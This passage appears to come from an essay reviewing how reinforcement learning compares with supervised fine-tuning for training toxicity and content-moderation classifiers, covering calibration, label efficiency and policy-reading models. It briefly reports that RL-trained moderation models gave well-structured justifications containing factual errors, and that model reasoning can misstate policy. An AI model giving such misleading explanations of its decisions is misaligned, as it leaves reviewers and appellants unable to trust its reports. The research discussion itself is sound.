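In *ClaHF* (May 2026), Xu, Zhu and colleagues applied the full RLHF procedure to text classification without collecting human comparisons. They started with a classifier trained by SFT. For each training text, they then ranked all the possible labels by how close their meanings were to the correct label. For a sentence labelled "positive" on a five-point scale, the ranking was positive, very positive, neutral, negative, very negative.

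A reward model learned to reproduce these rankings. Its loss gave a weight of 0.8 to placing the correct label above the others and 0.2 to ordering the rest. PPO then trained the classifier to choose labels that scored well, with an adaptive KL penalty to keep it near a fixed distance from its starting point.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with nine language and code models. The table shows the average changes compared with SFT alone:

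| Task | Accuracy (percentage points) | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | +0.25 | −1.96 |
| Sentiment, five levels | +1.54 | −1.78 |
| Emotions | +0.61 | −0.94 |
| Sentiment, two levels | +0.68 | −1.70 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | +0.92 | −1.21 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | +1.24 (a correlation, not accuracy) | −1.92 |
| Flaws in computer code | +0.85 | −3.33 |
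| Duplicated computer code | +0.40 | −1.20 |

The accuracy gains are small but consistent, and the better calibration shows that reinforcement learning does not have to make a classifier overconfident. However, none of the tasks concerns harm, and for most of them people can agree on the labels more easily than they can agree on what is toxic.

The gains also probably do not come from preferences. Xu and colleagues derived every ranking from the original labels, and they acknowledge that noise and bias in those labels limit the reward model. With only two labels, the ranking gives only the correct label, and the reward model's loss is the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier. Yet accuracy also rose on the two-label tasks, so something other than extra preference information must have helped.

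The additional training is one possible explanation for the improvement, since the classifier went through another stage and learned from a second model. Xu and colleagues compared ClaHF only with standard SFT, not with simpler ways of reducing overconfidence such as label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards a target slightly below 100%. In a test on the emotions data, ranking the correct label above the rest accounted for more of the improvement than ordering the wrong labels did. Accuracy was 92.57% with SFT, 93.15% when only the correct label was ranked above the rest, and 93.62% with the full ranking.

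### Learning from a few hundred expert labels

Reinforcement learning may still be worth using if it needs fewer labels, because good labels for content moderation are slow to produce. At Meta, policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers to apply it. Collecting a few thousand reliable labels usually takes several months.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether Meta could train moderation classifiers with fewer labelled examples. They used three of the company's moderation tasks and mainly trained a model with 7 billion parameters. The model read a written policy and a piece of content, reasoned step by step, and decided whether the content broke the policy. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding it for matching the expert label.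 With a few hundred examples, it often did as well as or better than a model trained with SFT on tens of thousands.

The researchers report that data efficiency improved 10 to 100 times, though the higher figure depends on choosing the examples carefully. They had a model answer each of 677 examples six times and kept the 61 on which its answers differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677, and roughly matched SFT on its full dataset.

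The comparison may flatter reinforcement learning, because its examples came from the same sampling process as the test set and were of high quality. If the larger SFT dataset was noisier or less similar to the test, some of the advantage came from the data. The gain from adding reinforcement learning after SFT also shrank as the SFT data grew. It was typically 5 to 15 percentage points after SFT on thousands of examples and much smaller after tens of thousands. (The measure was the share of violations the classifier catches when 90% of its flags are correct.)

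Rewarding only the final label shortened the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and they often contained almost nothing before the answer. Liu and colleagues therefore added rewards for format, reasonable length, and meeting a rubric. A judge used the rubric to assess the reasoning, such as whether the model had correctly compared two profile pictures. On one task, adding the rubric to the other rewards raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.54 to 0.60 for another. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

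*BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in advertisements on a short-video platform, where violations include exaggerated claims about income. A prediction counted as correct only if it identified both the general type of problem and the specific violation. Accuracy was 78.3% after SFT on 5,000 examples and 80.1% after GRPO with a reward for correct labels. It rose to 91.4% when a second model also critiqued the reasoning against the moderation guidelines. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the model more information about what good reasoning looks like. However, the researchers measured this on their own benchmark.

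These experiments provide reasonable evidence for using reinforcement learning when labels are scarce, but much less evidence about learning a vague target from preferences. Meta's model was given the written policy, experts had already agreed how to apply it, and the reward compared the model's answers with the experts' labels. The model therefore didn't have to infer what "harmful" meant from comparisons.

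### Whether the reward model earns its place

Policy optimisation trains a model to find high-scoring outputs, which is useful for a chatbot that can write countless responses but less so when there are only two possible labels. A developer can use the reward model to score both "toxic" and "not toxic", then convert the difference between the scores into a probability with the logistic function. For the sarcastic comment, this gives 60%. The reward model is already a classifier, and further training only teaches another model to reproduce its answers, usually with more confidence.

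In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect little from the extra step. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training a reward model and then optimising against it produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preferences. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions. In practice, the two-step method often works better for writing tasks. Their preferred explanation, which they tested on summarisation, is that learning to recognise a good answer is easier than learning to produce one. That advantage should largely disappear for a one-word label, since producing the right label and recognising it are the same task.

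The best reply is that modern classifiers often write out reasoning before they give a label. If a model reasons for 200 words first, the number of possible outputs is enormous again, and some lines of reasoning lead to the right label more often than others. Reinforcement learning can make the more successful lines of reasoning more common, even when no human has written examples to imitate. Meta's results fit this explanation, since its model reasoned before deciding.

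A reward model also adds a second source of error. Suppose it scores the right label higher for 90% of comments, and the trained classifier reproduces the reward model's label 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the classifier is right about 86% of the time, because most copying errors turn a right label into a wrong one. More generally, as Swamy and colleagues point out, passing data through a reward model can lose information but cannot create any.

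One defence of this method is that the reward model can score unlabelled comments, which gives the classifier more training data. But SFT can use such comments too, by training on a good classifier's predictions. Developers can also drop the reward model and compare each answer directly with a human label, as Liu and colleagues did for the accuracy part of their reward. This removes the second source of error but also the preference learning, leaving reinforcement learning on ordinary labels.

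Researchers call this reinforcement learning with *verifiable* rewards, but the name is misleading when the target is contested. A program can verify that the answer matches the label but not that the label is right. If 60% of raters consider a comment toxic and each training pass uses one rater's vote, the answer "toxic" gets an average reward of 0.6 and "not toxic" gets 0.4. If the model starts out giving each answer half the time and β is 0.1, full optimisation leads it to answer "toxic" 88% of the time.

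### Confidence that no longer reflects doubt

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and GRPO on OpenAI Moderation, a set of texts labelled safe or unsafe. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 500 examples, without a KL penalty, and tested them on the rest. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to the label it outputs.

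| Model | Wrong labels, SFT | Calibration error, SFT | Wrong labels, GRPO | Calibration error, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 16.3% | 3.5% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 4 billion parameters | 12.5% | 5.3% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 11.9% | 3.9% | 11.2% | 10.7% |

The GRPO models made fewer mistakes, though the difference was small for the largest model. But their calibration error was almost equal to their share of wrong labels, as it would be if they were close to 100% confident in every answer, including the wrong ones. Yaldiz and colleagues found that most of the models' confidence scores were close to 100%. A site cannot use such scores to decide which comments to send to a moderator.

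This does not quite prove that optimisation created the overconfidence, because the untrained models were overconfident too, with calibration errors between 16% and 24%. The GRPO models also reasoned before answering, while the SFT models output a label straight away. Once a model has written "so this comment is unsafe", the label that follows is almost certain, however uncertain it was at the start. Yaldiz and colleagues found that even before training, the models' reasoning almost never led to a well-calibrated final answer that GRPO could have reinforced. They therefore added a training term that directly adjusts the label's probability, which lowered calibration error by up to 9 points at about the same accuracy.

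*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) gives a cleaner demonstration that an algorithm can create overconfidence. Its models had to state the probability of an uncertain yes-or-no event, and their reward was the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. The average reward is highest when a model states the true probability, such as 60% when 60% of raters call a comment toxic.

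Models trained with PPO learned to give calibrated probabilities, and those trained with standard GRPO did not. On simulated data, calibration error was 0.005 with PPO and 0.239 with GRPO. The GRPO model gave the highest available probability to every event with a true probability above one half, and the lowest to every event below it. Accuracy was 75% for both, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. For a language model trained on the results of gene-editing experiments, calibration error was 0.038 with PPO and 0.292 with GRPO.

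The cause is that GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. Suppose the model gives two answers for the probability that the sarcastic comment is toxic, 80% and 95%. If the rater calls the comment toxic, the 95% answer scores 0.17 higher. If the rater disagrees, it scores 1.39 lower. If 60% of raters call the comment toxic, the 95% answer therefore scores 0.45 lower on average, and training should make it rarer. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the 95% answer, which scores higher 60% of the time, gets the higher average reward and becomes more common. When Bereket and Leskovec left out the division, calibration error on the simulated data fell to 0.002.

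The objection therefore holds only for some combinations of algorithm and reward. ClaHF improved calibration with PPO, a controlled KL penalty and a classifier that did not write out its reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that their model's probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and reduced this by sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the results. If six of ten lines of reasoning end in "toxic", the average is about 60%. But training may make the lines of reasoning less varied, which would make averaging less useful. On one Meta task, taking the majority of 32 answers instead of a single answer raised accuracy from 72% to 77% before reinforcement learning, but only from 82% to 83% afterwards.

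These tests on moderation data measured one kind of calibration, comparing confidence with a single reference label for each text. A classifier could be right about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence and still fail to identify which comments people disagree about. For a contested target, developers should compare the classifier's probabilities with the share of raters who chose each label, which requires several ratings of each comment.

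### Different training methods on the same labels

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, tried several training methods on AIMS, a small dataset of 1,275 prompts. They chose prompts to which a group of preliminary classifiers had given an average probability of harm between 35% and 65%. Six students wrote a sentence describing what each user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "safe" or "harmful". The students' agreement on those two labels was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55).

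SFT trained a model to write the user's intent and then the label. DPO started from the SFT model, with the student's answer as the chosen response and one of the model's own mistaken readings as the rejected one. GRPO rewarded correct labels, and one version also rewarded descriptions of intent that matched the student's. In distillation, a smaller model learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning. The table gives F1 scores for harmful prompts, averaged over five benchmarks and separately for ToxicChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot.

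| Model | Training | Average F1 | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.749 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO (selected run) | 0.812 | 0.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO, label reward | 0.818 | 0.685 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO, label and intent rewards | 0.836 | 0.743 |
| Gemma 3 12B | SFT | 0.808 | 0.727 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Distillation | 0.822 | 0.702 |

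DPO is the method here that most resembles learning from preferences, but its average score was almost the same as that of SFT. The table shows the DPO run that did best on validation data, while the average across ten runs with different sets of rejected responses was 0.795. The rejected responses also came from the model, not from a person choosing between two answers, so the experiment does not test human comparisons.

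GRPO's advantage is larger, but the GRPO classifier reasons before answering and takes about 25 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 5 for SFT. Part of its lead over SFT may come from the reasoning rather than from reinforcement learning.

The annotations mattered about as much as the algorithm. On the validation data, SFT scored 0.750 when the model had to state the user's intent before the label and 0.668 when it gave only the label. In a separate distillation test, Ferrao and colleagues kept the prompts and method fixed. Replacing the original labels with the students' labels raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the students' descriptions of intent raised it to 0.822. A toxicity classifier might benefit similarly from learning whether a writer is using a slur or quoting it.

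All these classifiers learned from a binary label, although the students could say they were unsure. The obvious alternative is to run SFT with every rater's answer as a separate label, which needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Earlier evidence that chatbots became less toxic when trained on all ratings gives this approach some indirect support.

The drawback is the cost of collecting several ratings per text. Only 225 of the AIMS prompts had more than one annotation, so most of them had no spread of ratings. The method also predicts how many people would object to a comment but not why. If the raters do not resemble the site's users, it will predict the raters' votes rather than the users'.

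A fair test of RLHF would compare it with SFT on all ratings, using the same pool of raters and the same budget. One group would compare comments and another would rate them one at a time. The better classifier would be the one that more accurately predicts the votes of new raters. None of the studies here ran that experiment on toxicity. Until someone does, SFT on all ratings seems the more sensible default because it is simpler and can represent a divided vote directly.

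### Decisions that people can question

When a filter removes someone's comment, that person may want to know why. A reward of 1.7 or a probability of 98% does not explain the removal, and the person cannot argue that the filter misapplied a standard that nobody wrote down. With a written rule, they can argue that their comment does not break it or that the rule is unfair, and a moderator can reconsider the case by the same rule.

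A model's ability to explain its decisions is a limited defence of learned classifiers, because an explanation written after training for correct labels may not give the real reason for the label. Besides the shrinking explanations, Liu and colleagues found that when they applied reinforcement learning after SFT, the model produced well-structured arguments for the expected label that contained more factual errors. A better defence is that people can test a classifier's behaviour. Chehbouni and colleagues found unequal treatment of social groups by swapping identity terms in otherwise identical prompts, and a site could run the same check on its filter. This exposes general faults, but it does little for a person whose comment was removed.

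Another option is a classifier that reads a written policy each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can edit the policy and apply the new version immediately. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers.

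This approach still uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI developed it for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for matching experts' judgements about how a policy applies. This training teaches the model to apply whatever rules the developer chooses. Separating the rules from the training is useful for a contested target because people can still dispute the rules.

The models often make mistakes when applying policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model judged each text under several policies at once and had to get every verdict right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The report also warns that the reasoning can misstate the policy, so a person who appeals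 should get a new decision based on the policy itself, not a defence of the model's reasoning.

The wording of the policy probably also matters a good deal. On ToxicChat, OpenAI measured an F1 score of 0.793 for the larger model, using a short prompt adapted from its internal policies. Ferrao and colleagues followed the format on the model's download page and got 0.643. Differences in how the two teams ran the benchmark may explain some of the gap, but developers can't count on the model to make a vague policy precise.

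OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reads a policy, and that running such a model on every item takes a lot of computing power. It therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that may be a problem, and Safety Reasoner examines only that content. A comment site could do the same with a classifier trained on the full spread of ratings. It could send comments on which raters would probably disagree to a model given the site's rules, and the hardest of those to a person. But this only works if the first classifier still gives the sarcastic comment a score of 60%. If the score were 98%, neither the model nor a person would check the comment against the rule.
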